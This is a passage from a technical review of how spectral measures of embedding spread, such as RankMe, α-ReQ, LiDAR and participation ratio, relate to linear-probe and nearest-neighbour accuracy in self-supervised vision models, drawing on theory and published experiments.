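How much spread matters depends on the probe. Arputharaj and colleagues' closed-form classifier adds 0.001 to each eigenvalue of XᵀX, and these eigenvalues grow with the number of images. For 50,000 embeddings of length 1 with 1,000 features, the average eigenvalue is 50, so the penalty shrinks a typical weight by only 0.002%. The probe is therefore nearly unregularised, but it first scales each embedding to length 1, so a linear map applied before that scaling could still change its accuracy.

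Garrido and colleagues instead train their ImageNet probe by gradient descent for 30 epochs with a small weight penalty, so its accuracy may well depend on the spectrum. They argue in RankMe's favour that it is higher for even spectra, which make a probe easier to train. If this is why RankMe works, its correlation with accuracy should weaken when the probe is trained for longer or when the features are first rescaled to have equal variance along their principal directions. This comparison would show whether RankMe measures the useful information in the features or only how quickly a particular probe can learn from them.

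### Whether the labels follow the leading directions

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, extend the ridge calculation to a limited number of training examples. Their theory covers regression with any fixed similarity function between inputs. A ridge-penalised linear probe is the case where the similarity is the dot product of two embeddings. With P training examples, the average share of each weight that the regression learns is

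Pλᵢ / (Pλᵢ + κ), where κ = p + Σ κλᵢ / (κ + Pλᵢ)

and p is the ridge penalty on the total squared error. Even when p is zero, κ stays positive if there are fewer examples than directions. A small training set thus acts as a penalty in itself.

According to the formula, a probe with 2,048 features, 500 training images, no penalty and no noise in the labels learns 24% of every weight when all directions have equal variance, and its test error is 76% of the labels' variance. If ten directions instead have a variance of 1 and the other 2,038 have a variance of 0.001, the error falls to about 0.001% when the labels depend only on the ten strong directions, but rises to 77% when they depend only on the weak ones. The participation ratio drops from 2,048 to 14.5 in both cases, so the same loss of spread can either nearly eliminate the error or slightly increase it.

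Extra directions also add error when labels are noisy, even though the Eckart–Young bound can only fall as exact rank rises. For an unpenalised probe with more examples than directions, Canatar and colleagues' formula for equal variances gives an added error of σ² / (P/d − 1), where σ² is the noise variance, P the number of examples and d the number of directions. The same result holds for unequal variances, by the linear-map argument. With 10,000 examples, 100 directions add error equal to 1% of the noise variance, and 2,048 directions add 26%.

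Canatar and colleagues measure how well labels match a set of features using the cumulative power C(ρ), the share of the label function's variance that lies along the ρ leading directions. On the same inputs, a labelling with a higher C(ρ) than another at every ρ has a lower relative error at every training-set size. In their test on handwritten digits, a regression needed fewer examples to tell 0s from 1s than to tell 8s from 9s. The two pairs had very similar spectra, but the cumulative power rose faster for 0s and 1s. Computing C(ρ) requires labels, whereas effective rank and participation ratio are meant to be used without them.

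In the brain-scan study, the label information is mostly in the leading principal components. Keeping only as many components as the effective rank recovered 88%, 103% and 87% of the full features' advantage over guessing in three datasets. The next equally large block of components did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.669 against 0.914 for the full features on the sex-prediction task. The dataset with the highest effective rank, 174, had the weakest label signal (0.587), and the one with the lowest, 63, had the strongest. The datasets involve different conditions and different numbers of people, so this comparison is weak evidence about spread, but it does show that effective rank can be badly misleading across tasks.

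The same study rotated the leading directions of one group's features while keeping the mean and the covariance spectrum fixed. The AUROC of a classifier trained on another group from the same hospital fell from about 0.63 to 0.53. An equally large rotation along a direction unrelated to the labels barely changed the AUROC. A probe retrained on the rotated features would recover, since a rotation is an invertible linear map. The result therefore applies to using an existing classifier on new data, and it comes from only six sites.

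### α-ReQ and the ideal rate of decay

RankMe treats more spread as better, but Agrawal and colleagues claim that features work best with an intermediate amount. Their measure, α-ReQ, assumes that the i-th covariance eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−α) and estimates α by fitting a straight line to the eigenvalues on logarithmic axes. Equal eigenvalues give α = 0, and a collapsed spectrum gives a large α. They put the best value near 1, which matches recordings from the visual cortex of mice and monkeys and gives a spectrum far less spread out than an even one.

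Part of the reasoning comes from Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*. They studied regressions with more features than examples, which can fit every noisy training label exactly, and asked when the fit with the smallest weights still predicts well. Let rₖ be the stable rank of the spectrum after removing its k largest eigenvalues, and Rₖ the participation ratio of the same remainder. Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a constant times the number of examples, n. If k* is small enough relative to n, the error caused by label noise is, up to constant factors,

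σ² (k*/n + n/Rₖ*).

The strong directions before k* carry the signal, and the many weak directions after it absorb the noise. Learning the signal reliably also requires the stable rank of the whole spectrum to be small compared with n. Good prediction therefore requires a spectrum that is concentrated overall but has a widely spread tail. With 1,000 examples, ten directions of variance 1 and 100,000 of variance 0.0001 satisfy both conditions. The overall stable rank is 20, the tail's participation ratio is 100,000, and the noise term is about 0.02σ². A single measure of spread cannot show whether both conditions hold, because the spread must be low across the whole spectrum and high in the tail.

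The number 1 comes from Bartlett and colleagues' result for infinitely many dimensions. If the k-th eigenvalue is k^(−α) ln^(−β)(k + 1), overfitting becomes harmless as n grows only when α = 1 and β > 1. A pure 1/k decay doesn't qualify because its eigenvalues add up to infinity. The requirement is much looser in a finite space whose dimension grows faster than n, which Bartlett and colleagues regard as the more typical case. There, overfitting can become harmless even with an exponentially decaying spectrum if every direction also has a small, equal amount of extra variance, within certain limits. The theory doesn't describe a standard ImageNet probe, which has about 600 times as many training images as features and can't fit every label exactly.

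Agrawal and colleagues also show that the time gradient descent needs to fit N training examples grows as N^α, which counts against a large α, and that an upper bound on test error loosens as α falls. Together these results suggest an intermediate α, but neither shows that 1 is the best value. A probe can also classify well without fully fitting its weakest directions, and a looser upper bound doesn't imply a higher error.

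They measured α in successive layers of nine ImageNet-trained networks and trained probes on two other datasets, one of objects and one of indoor scenes. In the deepest layers, α was near 1 and accuracy was highest. But deeper layers of an object-recognition network should be better at recognising objects for other reasons. And because all nine networks ended near 1, the result can't help much in choosing between them. The reported correlation with accuracy is −0.922 both for α above 1 and for α below it. If accuracy peaks at 1, the two correlations should have opposite signs, so it is unclear what that figure measures.

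Comparing training runs avoids the problem of depth. Agrawal and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with Barlow Twins, a self-supervised method that penalises redundancy between features, and varied the penalty, the projector's width and the learning rate. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, α tracked probe accuracy, but the training loss did not. Estimating α on ImageNet took 4 minutes, compared with 58 for a probe. Their model-selection procedure still needs some labels because it trains probes on promising models to find the best range of α. In their own runs, Garrido and colleagues did not find that accuracy tended to rise as α approached 1. They also found that a power law fits collapsed embeddings poorly.

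### Neural collapse and the cost of fitting one set of classes

Ordinary supervised training can produce features with little spread and high accuracy. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers after they stopped making errors on the training set. The features of each class shrank towards a single point. The class means moved towards equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible, and the classifier's weights lined up with them. They called this neural collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes "model collapse", an unrelated phenomenon, as a failure of generative models trained on their own output.

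Fully collapsed class means have exactly C − 1 nonzero singular values, all equal. If the classes are also equally common, the rank, entropy effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank of the training features all equal C − 1, which is the lowest rank at which the Eckart–Young bound is zero. For a ten-class dataset, all four measures are 9, whether the network has 512 features or 2,048. They then depend only on the number of training classes, not on how good the network is.

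In 18 of 21 combinations of dataset and network, test accuracy was higher at the end of training than when training error first reached zero. The median gain was only 0.35 percentage points, and on ImageNet two of the three networks got worse. The gains may come from longer training and lower learning rates rather than from collapse. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse in the same way on test images as on training images. It also describes several settings in which more collapse on the training set accompanied lower accuracy, both on test images from the same source and on new tasks.

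*Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect on new tasks most clearly. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine loss functions and fitted L2-penalised linear probes to eight other datasets. They measured class separation as 1 minus the ratio of the average cosine distance within a class to the average cosine distance overall. It ranged from 0.35 for standard softmax cross-entropy to 0.85 for squared error. Losses with more class separation gave less transferable features, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

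They changed the temperature of a cosine-based softmax to vary class separation within a single loss. The table shows ImageNet accuracy and the accuracy of linear probes on three other datasets.

| Temperature | Class separation | ImageNet | Stanford Cars | Food-101 | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.236 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 73.4% | 91.7% |
| 0.03 | 0.475 | 77.5% | 51.8% | 69.1% | 92.3% |
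| 0.05 | 0.634 | 77.6% | 38.6% | 62.8% | 91.0% |
| 0.08 | 0.770 | 77.6% | 25.7% | 53.7% | 89.3% |

ImageNet accuracy didn't change between temperatures of 0.05 and 0.08, but accuracy on Stanford Cars fell by 13 points. A network that places all images of one ImageNet class close together shrinks the differences needed for finer classification. The ridge calculation suggests one mechanism, which is that a penalised probe underuses directions that training has weakened. Training may also have removed some of the information entirely, and these accuracies aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

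Class separation is different from spread, so the table doesn't show that more spread transfers better. Kornblith and colleagues also report how much the angles between class means vary, which is enough to estimate the participation ratio of the means after scaling them to equal length. It is about 66 for softmax and 890 for squared error, so squared error spreads its class means most evenly even though it has by far the worst transfer. Variation within classes makes up 65% of the total for softmax and 15% for squared error, so a measure computed on all the embeddings could show more spread for either loss.

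The ranking of the losses also depends on the classes in the new task. When Kornblith and colleagues fitted new probes for the original 1,000 ImageNet classes, using 40,000 images the networks had not trained on, softmax features did worst and features with more class separation did substantially better. Pets, the one transfer dataset where slightly more separation helped, shares 25 of its 37 breeds with ImageNet. Any measure computed from unlabelled images would give each network the same score for both kinds of task, so it could not rank the networks correctly on both.

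## What spread does to nearest-neighbour classification

Rescaling the features can change a nearest-neighbour classifier's predictions because the classifier, unlike a linear probe, has no weights it can change to undo the rescaling. Suppose a test embedding lies at (0, 0), a training image of a cat at (1, 0) and one of a dog at (0, 2). The cat is closer. Multiplying the first feature by 3 moves the cat to (3, 0), so the dog becomes closer, even though the features hold the same information as before. Shifts, rotations and changes of overall size leave every Euclidean neighbour unchanged, but most other linear maps can change which neighbour is nearest.

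Those same operations leave the centred effective rank and participation ratio unchanged. The linear-map objection of Thilak and colleagues is weaker here, because a map that changes the spectrum usually changes the classifier's predictions too. But the shuffling thought experiment from *α-ReQ* applies in full, so spread alone cannot determine accuracy.

### Many directions make distances nearly equal

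Take two independent embeddings from one Gaussian distribution with covariance eigenvalues λᵢ. Their difference along principal direction i has variance 2λᵢ, so their squared distance is Σ 2λᵢzᵢ², where the zᵢ are independent standard normal variables. Each zᵢ² has mean 1 and variance 2. The squared distance therefore has mean 2Σλᵢ and variance 8Σλᵢ², and its standard deviation relative to its mean is

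√(8Σλᵢ²) / (2Σλᵢ) = √(2 / PR).

The standard deviation of squared distances is 71% of their mean at a participation ratio of 4, and 10% at a participation ratio of 200. The entropy effective rank has no such exact relation to distances.

A difference between classes has to be detectable despite this variation. Suppose two classes have the same covariance, and the squared distance between their centres is a quarter of the total variance within a class. Pairs from different classes are then 12.5% further apart on average, in squared distance, than pairs from the same class. That gap is hard to detect when squared distances vary by 71%, but much easier when they vary by 10%. Suppose also that the centres differ in a direction in which neither class varies. A random embedding from the wrong class is then closer to a test embedding than a random one from the right class about 43% of the time when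 the variance is spread equally over 4 directions, and about 15% of the time when it is spread equally over 200.

Whether extra directions help depends on where their variance comes from. With 40 directions of variance 1 and a squared distance of 10 between the class centres, an embedding from the wrong class is closer than one from the right class 32% of the time. Spreading the same total variance over 200 directions lowers this error rate to 15%, because the noise averages out. Adding 160 directions of variance 1 to the original 40 also gives a participation ratio of 200, but it raises the error rate from 32% to 42%, because the total variance grows fivefold while the distance between the centres stays the same.

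### Classifying by distance to class averages

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, derived an error formula for a close relative of the nearest-neighbour classifier. It averages the embeddings of m training examples per class and assigns a test embedding to the class with the closer average. When the test embedding belongs to class a and the alternative is class b, the error rate is about H(SNR), where H(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x, and

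SNR = ½ [S + (V_b/V_a − 1)/m] / √[1/(mD) + O_b/m + O_a].

V_a and V_b are the total variances within classes a and b, and S is the squared distance between the class centres divided by V_a. D is the participation ratio of class a's covariance. O_a and O_b measure how much each class varies along the line joining the centres. If V_a and V_b are equal, each O is S times the fraction of that class's variance that lies along that line.

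The average of a few examples differs from the true centre, and so does the test embedding. The inner product of these two deviations adds noise to the comparison of distances, which produces the term 1/(mD). This noise is small in many dimensions because the two deviations are nearly at right angles. More examples also reduce it, but they don't reduce O_a, which comes from the test embedding.

The term with V_b/V_a favours the tighter class, whose average tends to be closer to its centre. This can make the error rate much higher for one class than the other. In one comparison of two flowers, the classifier recognised 87% of the prairie gentians but only 44% of the plumbagos.

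The next table applies the formula with S = 0.25 and equal class variances.

| Participation ratio within a class | Share of variance along the line between centres | Error, 5 examples | Error, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 16.6% | under 0.01% |
| 12 | 1% | 18.6% | 1.6% |
| 35 | 0% | 4.9% | under 0.01% |
| 35 | 1% | 9.0% | 0.9% |

With five examples, a higher participation ratio greatly reduces the error. With 100, most of the remaining error comes from variation along the line between the class centres. A linear probe could avoid some of this error by tilting its boundary.

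To test the formula, Sorscher and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes and gave it 1,000 new ones, with 500 images each. Choosing between two classes at a time, the classifier averaged 92.0% accuracy with one example per class and 98.6% with five. The predicted errors closely matched the measured ones across pairs of classes. The formula also fitted classifiers built on recordings of 168 sites in the visual cortex of macaques. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, confirmed it on human brain scans.

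The short formula from Sorscher and colleagues leaves out the overlap between the directions in which the two classes vary. St-Yves and colleagues include a term for it. If the classes have identical covariances, this term adds another 1/(mD) under the square root, and the 4.9% error in the table becomes 12%. A high participation ratio still helps, but it has to be higher to reach the same error when the classes share their noise directions.

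The formula describes class averages, so it doesn't carry over directly to the usual nearest-neighbour test. Sorscher and colleagues found that nearest neighbours did worse than class averages when examples were few, and that the number needed to catch up grew exponentially with dimension. Their fitted rule puts that number at exp(D/10) examples per class, where D is the number of principal components kept. This gives about 7 examples for 20 components and about 55 for 40. ImageNet has nearly 1,300 training images per class, far more than in the few-shot setting.

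### Spread within a class and across the dataset

The D in the formula is the participation ratio within one class, so measuring it requires labels. The participation ratio of a whole dataset also depends on the variation between class centres, and it can fall while classification improves.

Suppose ten equally common classes have centres spread evenly over nine directions, with a total variance of 1. Each class has a within-class variance of 20, spread evenly over 100 other directions. The participation ratio is 100 within a class and 107 for the whole dataset, and classification between two classes, with five examples of each, has an error of about 20%. If training shrinks the within-class variance from 20 to 1, the error practically disappears. The participation ratio stays at 100 within a class but drops to 33 for the whole dataset.

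Sorscher and colleagues found a similar pattern across the layers of trained networks. Few-shot error fell fairly steadily with depth, but the participation ratio within classes rose steeply in the early layers and then fell in the last few, where the classes moved further apart. St-Yves and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between class separation and the participation ratio of the classes, both across brain regions and across network layers. The formula treats S and D as separate quantities, but in practice one tends to fall as the other rises. A higher D is therefore weak evidence of higher accuracy unless S is also known.

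Estimating D also takes many images of each class. Sorscher and colleagues estimated D at about 35 for ResNet-50, using 500 images per class, and about 12 for the macaque recordings, using 50 per class. Correcting for sample size with the rule in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* would raise these estimates to roughly 38 and 16.

### Hubs

In high-dimensional spaces, some embeddings are among the nearest neighbours of very many others, while many are neighbours of none. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, call the first kind hubs. They drew 10,000 points from a standard normal distribution and counted how often each was among the five nearest neighbours of another point. The skewness of these counts, which is 0 for a symmetrical distribution, was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

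Hubs form because some points are closer than others to the centre of the data. With the mean at the origin, the squared distance between a query x and a stored point y is ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y. For Gaussian data, ‖y‖² contributes on average a third of the variance in the squared distances from a given query. A point with a small ‖y‖² is therefore closer than usual to every query. This hardly matters in 3 dimensions, where some of the 10,000 points lie very close to almost any query. In 100 dimensions no point is that close, and a point two standard deviations closer to the centre than average is dozens of times as likely as an average point to be a typical query's nearest neighbour.

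Radovanović and colleagues also examined 50 real datasets, including medical measurements, gene expression and text. Skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of features and 0.80 with intrinsic dimension. So greater spread may bring more hubs, although intrinsic dimension and participation ratio can differ widely.

Across the 50 datasets, the share of neighbours with the wrong label depended mainly on how often different classes occupied the same cluster (correlation 0.85) and had almost no correlation with skewness (−0.08), so more hubs need not mean more errors. Where classes overlap, however, a hub near the boundary can contribute to errors on many queries. Radovanović and colleagues gave less weight to the votes of points that were often neighbours of points from other classes. This improved nearest-neighbour accuracy on six datasets, which they had chosen for their fairly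 high dimension and overlapping classes.

*GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) found hubs in the embedding spaces used to evaluate generative models. Points spread evenly over a sphere have no hubs in any number of dimensions, because no point is more central than another. Scaling embeddings to length 1 therefore removes hubs from isotropic Gaussian data, but real embeddings are spread unevenly over the sphere and keep some hubs.

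An alternative is to correct the distances, for example by dividing the distance between two points by √(μᵢμⱼ), where μᵢ is point i's average distance to its nearest neighbours. Salvy and colleagues repeated this step until the averages were nearly equal. On all 17 combinations of dataset and embedding, this reduced hubs more than the other methods they tried. Such a correction can change a classifier's accuracy, but it doesn't change the embeddings, so their effective rank and participation ratio stay the same.

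### Whitening and removing leading directions

Whitening centres the embeddings, rotates them to their principal directions and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. This raises effective rank and participation ratio to their maximum, the number of directions kept. If spread by itself improved nearest-neighbour classification, full whitening would always give the highest accuracy.

There is good reason to expect whitening to help somewhat. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (2026) proves that, for two equally common classes, a least-squares probe on whitened features separates them along the line joining their centres. Classifying by the closer class centre uses the same line. On unwhitened features, only the probe can give less weight to directions with a lot of irrelevant variance. Whitening does some of this reweighting in advance, without labels.

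It also enlarges directions that contain only noise. Suppose each class varies along 10 directions with variance 25, 90 with variance 1 and 900 with variance 0.001. The centres of the many classes are spread evenly over the 90 directions with variance 1, and the squared distance between any two centres is 25. The table shows how often a random embedding from one wrong class would be closer to a query than a random embedding from the right class, assuming Gaussian data.

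| Treatment | Participation ratio, whole dataset | Wrong-class embedding closer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 46% |
| Full whitening | 1,000 | 42% |
| Whitening with 0.1 added to each eigenvalue | 120 | 26% |
| Remove the 10 largest directions | 92 | 24% |

Full whitening gives by far the highest participation ratio but almost no improvement in accuracy, because the 900 noise directions now dominate the distances. Adding a constant to each eigenvalue before dividing keeps the noise directions small. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) adds a constant of 10⁻⁴, after finding that plain whitening could amplify weak directions too much.

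*K-CLUE* (2026) shows how much whitening can help when the weakest directions are left out. It groups cells in microscope images by the distances between their frozen features. It keeps only enough principal components to hold 90% of the variance, then divides each one by its standard deviation raised to a power from 0 (no whitening) to 1 (full whitening). It reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for cells that carry the protein Ki67.

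| Network | Components kept | No whitening | Power 0.5 | Full whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B2 | 114 | 94.52% | 94.79% | 94.67% |
| ResNet-101 | 201 | 87.81% | 92.40% | 94.40% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 Tiny | 64 | 92.61% | 93.51% | 94.78% |

ResNet-101 gains a lot from whitening, while EfficientNet-B2 does best at a power of 0.9 and slightly worse with full whitening. After full whitening, ResNet-101 has about three times the participation ratio of ConvNeXt-V2 Tiny, yet the three models' scores are within 0.4 points of each other. This is a clustering task on one kind of image, so the result may not hold for nearest-neighbour classification in general. But it fits the view that whitening helped by reducing a few dominant directions and the final number of directions mattered little.

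Many retrieval systems compare embeddings by cosine similarity, but a large change in similarity can mean less than it appears to. *Semantic Matching of Behavioral Primitives for MUD-Based IoT Device Identification* (2026) whitened text embeddings that describe how networked devices behave. The average similarity between devices fell from 0.948 to 0.073, while effective rank rose only from 23.1 to 26.5, close to the maximum for 28 devices. In *Beyond coauthorship*, subtracting the mean, removing the leading direction and standardising each feature lowered the median similarity from a very high value to −0.010. The study attributes this to removing the leading direction, but subtracting the mean would by itself bring typical similarities close to zero. Neither change shows that the nearest neighbours became more accurate.

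Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that removing selected directions can help in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*. They found that embeddings from language models align with common but uninformative words. They used the matrix that turns a model's internal vectors into word scores to identify the directions most responsible, then removed them. This improved results on MTEB, a broad benchmark for text embeddings, by up to 14.1% and reduced the number of dimensions.

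Removing the directions of greatest variance can lower accuracy. *Linear Dimensionality Reduction for Word Embeddings in Tabular Data Classification* (2025) removed them from embeddings of job descriptions, on which a linear classifier had reached 59.16% accuracy. Accuracy fell significantly because those directions held much of the information that distinguished the classes.

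## Does effective rank pick the best training run?

Developers usually choose one self-supervised method and train it many times with different settings, such as learning rates and loss weights. If effective rank could pick the best of these runs, developers would not need labels to tune the method. Picking the best run should be easier than ranking unrelated networks, because the runs share an architecture, a training set and a loss. But spread alone can't determine the accuracy of a linear probe or a nearest-neighbour classifier, so only experiments can show whether effective rank works.

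### RankMe's test on 110 networks

Garrido and colleagues trained 110 ResNet-50 networks with five methods, mostly on ImageNet for 100 epochs. The methods were SimCLR, VICReg, a variant of each, and DINO, which trains a network to assign all views of an image to the same learned clusters. Within each method they varied settings that affect spread directly, such as the weights of VICReg's loss terms and SimCLR's temperature, which controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar images. They also varied the learning rate and weight decay. They computed RankMe on the 2048 projector outputs but measured accuracy on the encoder features, using ImageNet and ten other datasets.

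Among runs trained with the same method, those with a higher RankMe generally had higher accuracy, most clearly for DINO. There was no clear trend on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, because all the runs scored about the same. Garrido and colleagues give scatter plots instead of rank correlations, so it is hard to judge how strong the trend is among healthy runs.

They also counted the singular values above a small threshold, about 0.26% of the largest singular value for 25,600 images. This count had a correlation of 0.99 with RankMe and produced nearly the same plots. The count ignores how even the remaining singular values are, so the trend may mostly reflect how many directions had collapsed. If so, the results are stronger evidence that collapse hurts accuracy than that an even spread helps it.

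Garrido and colleagues choose a setting, such as the learning rate, by taking the value with the highest RankMe. Several values may tie because RankMe levels off, in which case the rule selects the first one to reach the maximum. For example, if five increasing loss weights give RankMe values of 400, 900, 1,500, 1,500 and 1,500, the rule selects the third weight. This tie-break works only for settings with a natural order. For other settings, the rule can only eliminate the runs below the maximum.

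The table compares the chosen runs with the best run according to ImageNet labels. All figures are linear-probe accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent. α-ReQ picks the run whose decay exponent α is closest to 1.

| Setting varied | Projector: best | Projector: RankMe | Projector: α-ReQ | Encoder: best | Encoder: RankMe | Encoder: α-ReQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, covariance weight | 59.7 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 68.2 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
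| VICReg, invariance weight | 59.7 | 59.7 | 59.2 | 68.2 | 67.9 | 67.5 |
| VICReg, learning rate | 59.7 | 59.7 | 36.2 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 59.5 |
| VICReg, weight decay | 59.7 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| SimCLR, temperature | 56.9 | 56.5 | 51.5 | 68.5 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| SimCLR, learning rate | 56.9 | 56.0 | 56.4 | 68.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |
| SimCLR, weight decay | 57.1 | 57.1 | 49.0 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 32.3 |
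| DINO, teacher temperature | 54.6 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 72.3 | 72.2 | 71.7 |
| DINO, student temperature | 64.8 | 64.8 | 53.3 | 72.4 | 72.4 | 66.2 |

The largest gap between α-ReQ and RankMe on projector outputs is for VICReg's learning rate, where the run selected using α-ReQ scores 36.2% and the one selected using RankMe scores 59.7%. On encoder features, which developers use in practice, the same comparison gives 59.5% and 68.2%.

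On encoder features, the runs RankMe chooses average 0.4 points below the best run, and those α-ReQ chooses average 6.5 points below. More than half of α-ReQ's deficit comes from one result, the 32.3% accuracy of the run it chose when tuning SimCLR's weight decay. That figure looks like a misprint or a failed probe, because the same run scores within two points of the run chosen with labels on each of the other ten datasets. Without it, α-ReQ's average deficit is 2.8 points.

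If most runs in a comparison are nearly as good as the best, a small deficit is weak evidence of a good ranking. But α-ReQ picked poor runs in several of these comparisons, and RankMe avoided them. This is fairly good evidence that RankMe can reject bad runs of these methods.

Averaged over all 11 datasets, the deficit is again about 0.4 points, but it is much larger in some cases. Among VICReg runs with different covariance weights, RankMe's choice scored 51.1% on Stanford Cars, while the run chosen by ImageNet labels scored 55.7%. Among VICReg runs with different weight decays, RankMe's choice scored 53.1% on CLEVR-Count, an object-counting test, while the run chosen by labels scored 56.8%.

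The case for RankMe depends on accuracy on projector outputs and accuracy on encoder features rising together, and the paper's plots broadly support this. But in the results for SimCLR's temperature, there is an exception on iNaturalist. The run chosen by RankMe beats the run chosen by ImageNet labels on projector outputs, 16.7% to 10.3%, but loses on encoder features, 37.8% to 39.2%. The run chosen by labels appears to be the same in both comparisons. So a measure that predicts accuracy on projector outputs may still pick the wrong encoder.

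Garrido and colleagues found similar curves when they replaced the linear probe with a nearest-neighbour classifier on ImageNet, or with a three-layer network on SUN397, a set of scene photographs. Marks and colleagues found that linear probes and nearest-neighbour classifiers tend to rank models almost identically on ImageNet, so the nearest-neighbour result adds little independent evidence.

The rule also worked reasonably well for networks trained on iNaturalist instead of ImageNet. The best VICReg run scored 36.96% on iNaturalist, and the run chosen by RankMe scored 36.89%. The best SimCLR run scored 28.60%, and the chosen run scored 27.14%. These networks had 8,192 projector outputs, and RankMe sometimes exceeded 2,048, the number of encoder features. A nonlinear projector can spread 2,048-dimensional features across more than 2,048 directions, but this adds no information to the encoder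 features. The RankMe paper therefore counts any value above 2,048 as 2,048.

For DINO, RankMe can be computed without images. The last layer of DINO's projector has one weight vector per cluster, and selecting runs by RankMe on those weights gave 72.3% and 72.4% accuracy on encoder features, which equalled the best.

The RankMe paper considers a high rank necessary but not sufficient for good accuracy. On Stanford Cars, for example, the best VICReg run did not have the highest rank. The paper also advises against using rank to compare different methods, because other factors also affect accuracy. SimCLR's projector outputs had a low rank, yet its best run reached 68.5% on encoder features, almost the same as VICReg's 68.6%.

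### Changing the spread directly

Changing a learning rate or a loss weight changes much more than the spectrum, so these comparisons can't show that spread itself raises accuracy. Adjusting the spectrum after training is a better test. He and Ozay (2022), in *Exploring the Gap between Collapsed & Whitened Features in Self-Supervised Learning*, describe the covariance spectrum by a power law with exponent β, as α-ReQ does with α. Their method, PostMan-Pat, modifies a trained encoder so that the eigenvalues of its feature covariance decay with a chosen β.

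PostMan-Pat improved few-label accuracy and transfer to new tasks across several training methods and encoder architectures. The degree of whitening mattered most when labels were scarce. This agrees with the ridge calculation for linear probes, where a small training set acts as a penalty. The result is good evidence that the spectrum matters when labels are few, but a developer still has to choose β. Arputharaj and colleagues say that He and Ozay also provide evidence that a higher stable rank goes with better performance.

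*Whitening Consistently Improves Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) adds a whitening layer during training. With a ResNet-18 encoder, the layer raised accuracy throughout training, most visibly for the self-supervised methods BYOL, DINO and SwAV. For most methods, nearest-neighbour accuracy rose as the largest singular value became less dominant. However, the layer changes both the final spectrum and what the network learns, so the gain may not come from greater spread.

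### How LiDAR discounts useless variation

Thilak and colleagues argue that training methods that prevent collapse may add variation in arbitrary directions just to keep the embeddings apart. RankMe counts this variation. Their alternative, LiDAR (linear discriminant analysis rank), counts only directions in which different images differ more than altered views of the same image do.

The calculation starts with n images and q views of each, made with the same alterations as in training. Let e be the embedding of one view, μₓ the average embedding of the views of image x, and μ the average over all images. Two covariance matrices then separate the variation between images from the variation between views:

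Σ_b = average over images of (μₓ − μ)(μₓ − μ)ᵀ

Σ_w = average over images and views of (e − μₓ)(e − μₓ)ᵀ + δI

The small constant δ ensures that Σ_w has an inverse. The next step rescales the space so that views of the same image vary equally in every direction:

Σ_lidar = Σ_w^(−1/2) Σ_b Σ_w^(−1/2).

LiDAR is the entropy effective rank of Σ_lidar, calculated with a small added constant like RankMe's. If both covariance matrices are diagonal, each eigenvalue of Σ_lidar is the variance between images divided by the variance between views (plus δ).

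Suppose an embedding has 100 directions, each with a total variance of 1. In ten of them, 99% of the variance is between images and 1% is between views of the same image, a ratio of 99. In the other 90, the percentages are reversed and the ratio is about 0.01. The covariance of all the views has 100 equal eigenvalues, so its effective rank is 100. LiDAR is 10.1, because the 90 directions with low ratios contribute almost nothing. Those directions are of little use in training, which rewards agreement between views of the same image.

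LiDAR also avoids the linear-map objection to effective rank. If an invertible matrix A transforms the embeddings, the covariance matrices Σ_w and Σ_b both change from Σ to AᵀΣA. The eigenvalues of Σ_lidar equal those of Σ_w⁻¹Σ_b, so they don't change if δ is negligible. Whitening the embeddings raises RankMe but leaves LiDAR the same.

The measure still depends on the choice of views. If training shifts colours at random, LiDAR gives less weight to directions that encode colour, even if a later task is to identify flowers by colour. It gives full weight to anything the views share, whether or not a later task needs it. LiDAR also doesn't depend on the overall size of the ratios. If the variance between images were 1% of the variance between views in each of 100 directions, LiDAR would be 100, although the views would hardly agree.

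LiDAR needs more passes through the network than RankMe. Thilak and colleagues used 1,000 images with 50 views each for I-JEPA, data2vec and DINO, and 10,000 images with ten views each for VICReg. The number of images, n, matters because the rank of Σ_b, and therefore LiDAR, can't exceed n − 1.

### RankMe against LiDAR

Thilak and colleagues trained sets of models with each method and compared both measures with linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet. They also computed RankMe on images altered in the same way as in training. I-JEPA and data2vec each have two copies of the encoder, a student that learns from the loss and a teacher whose weights are a slow average of the student's. For these methods, the table lists the student's LiDAR and RankMe on altered images.

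| Models | Tau: RankMe | Tau: RankMe, altered images | Tau: LiDAR | Accuracy chosen: RankMe | Accuracy chosen: RankMe, altered images | Accuracy chosen: LiDAR | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, grid search | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 56.8% | 67.9% | 67.9% | 70.6% |
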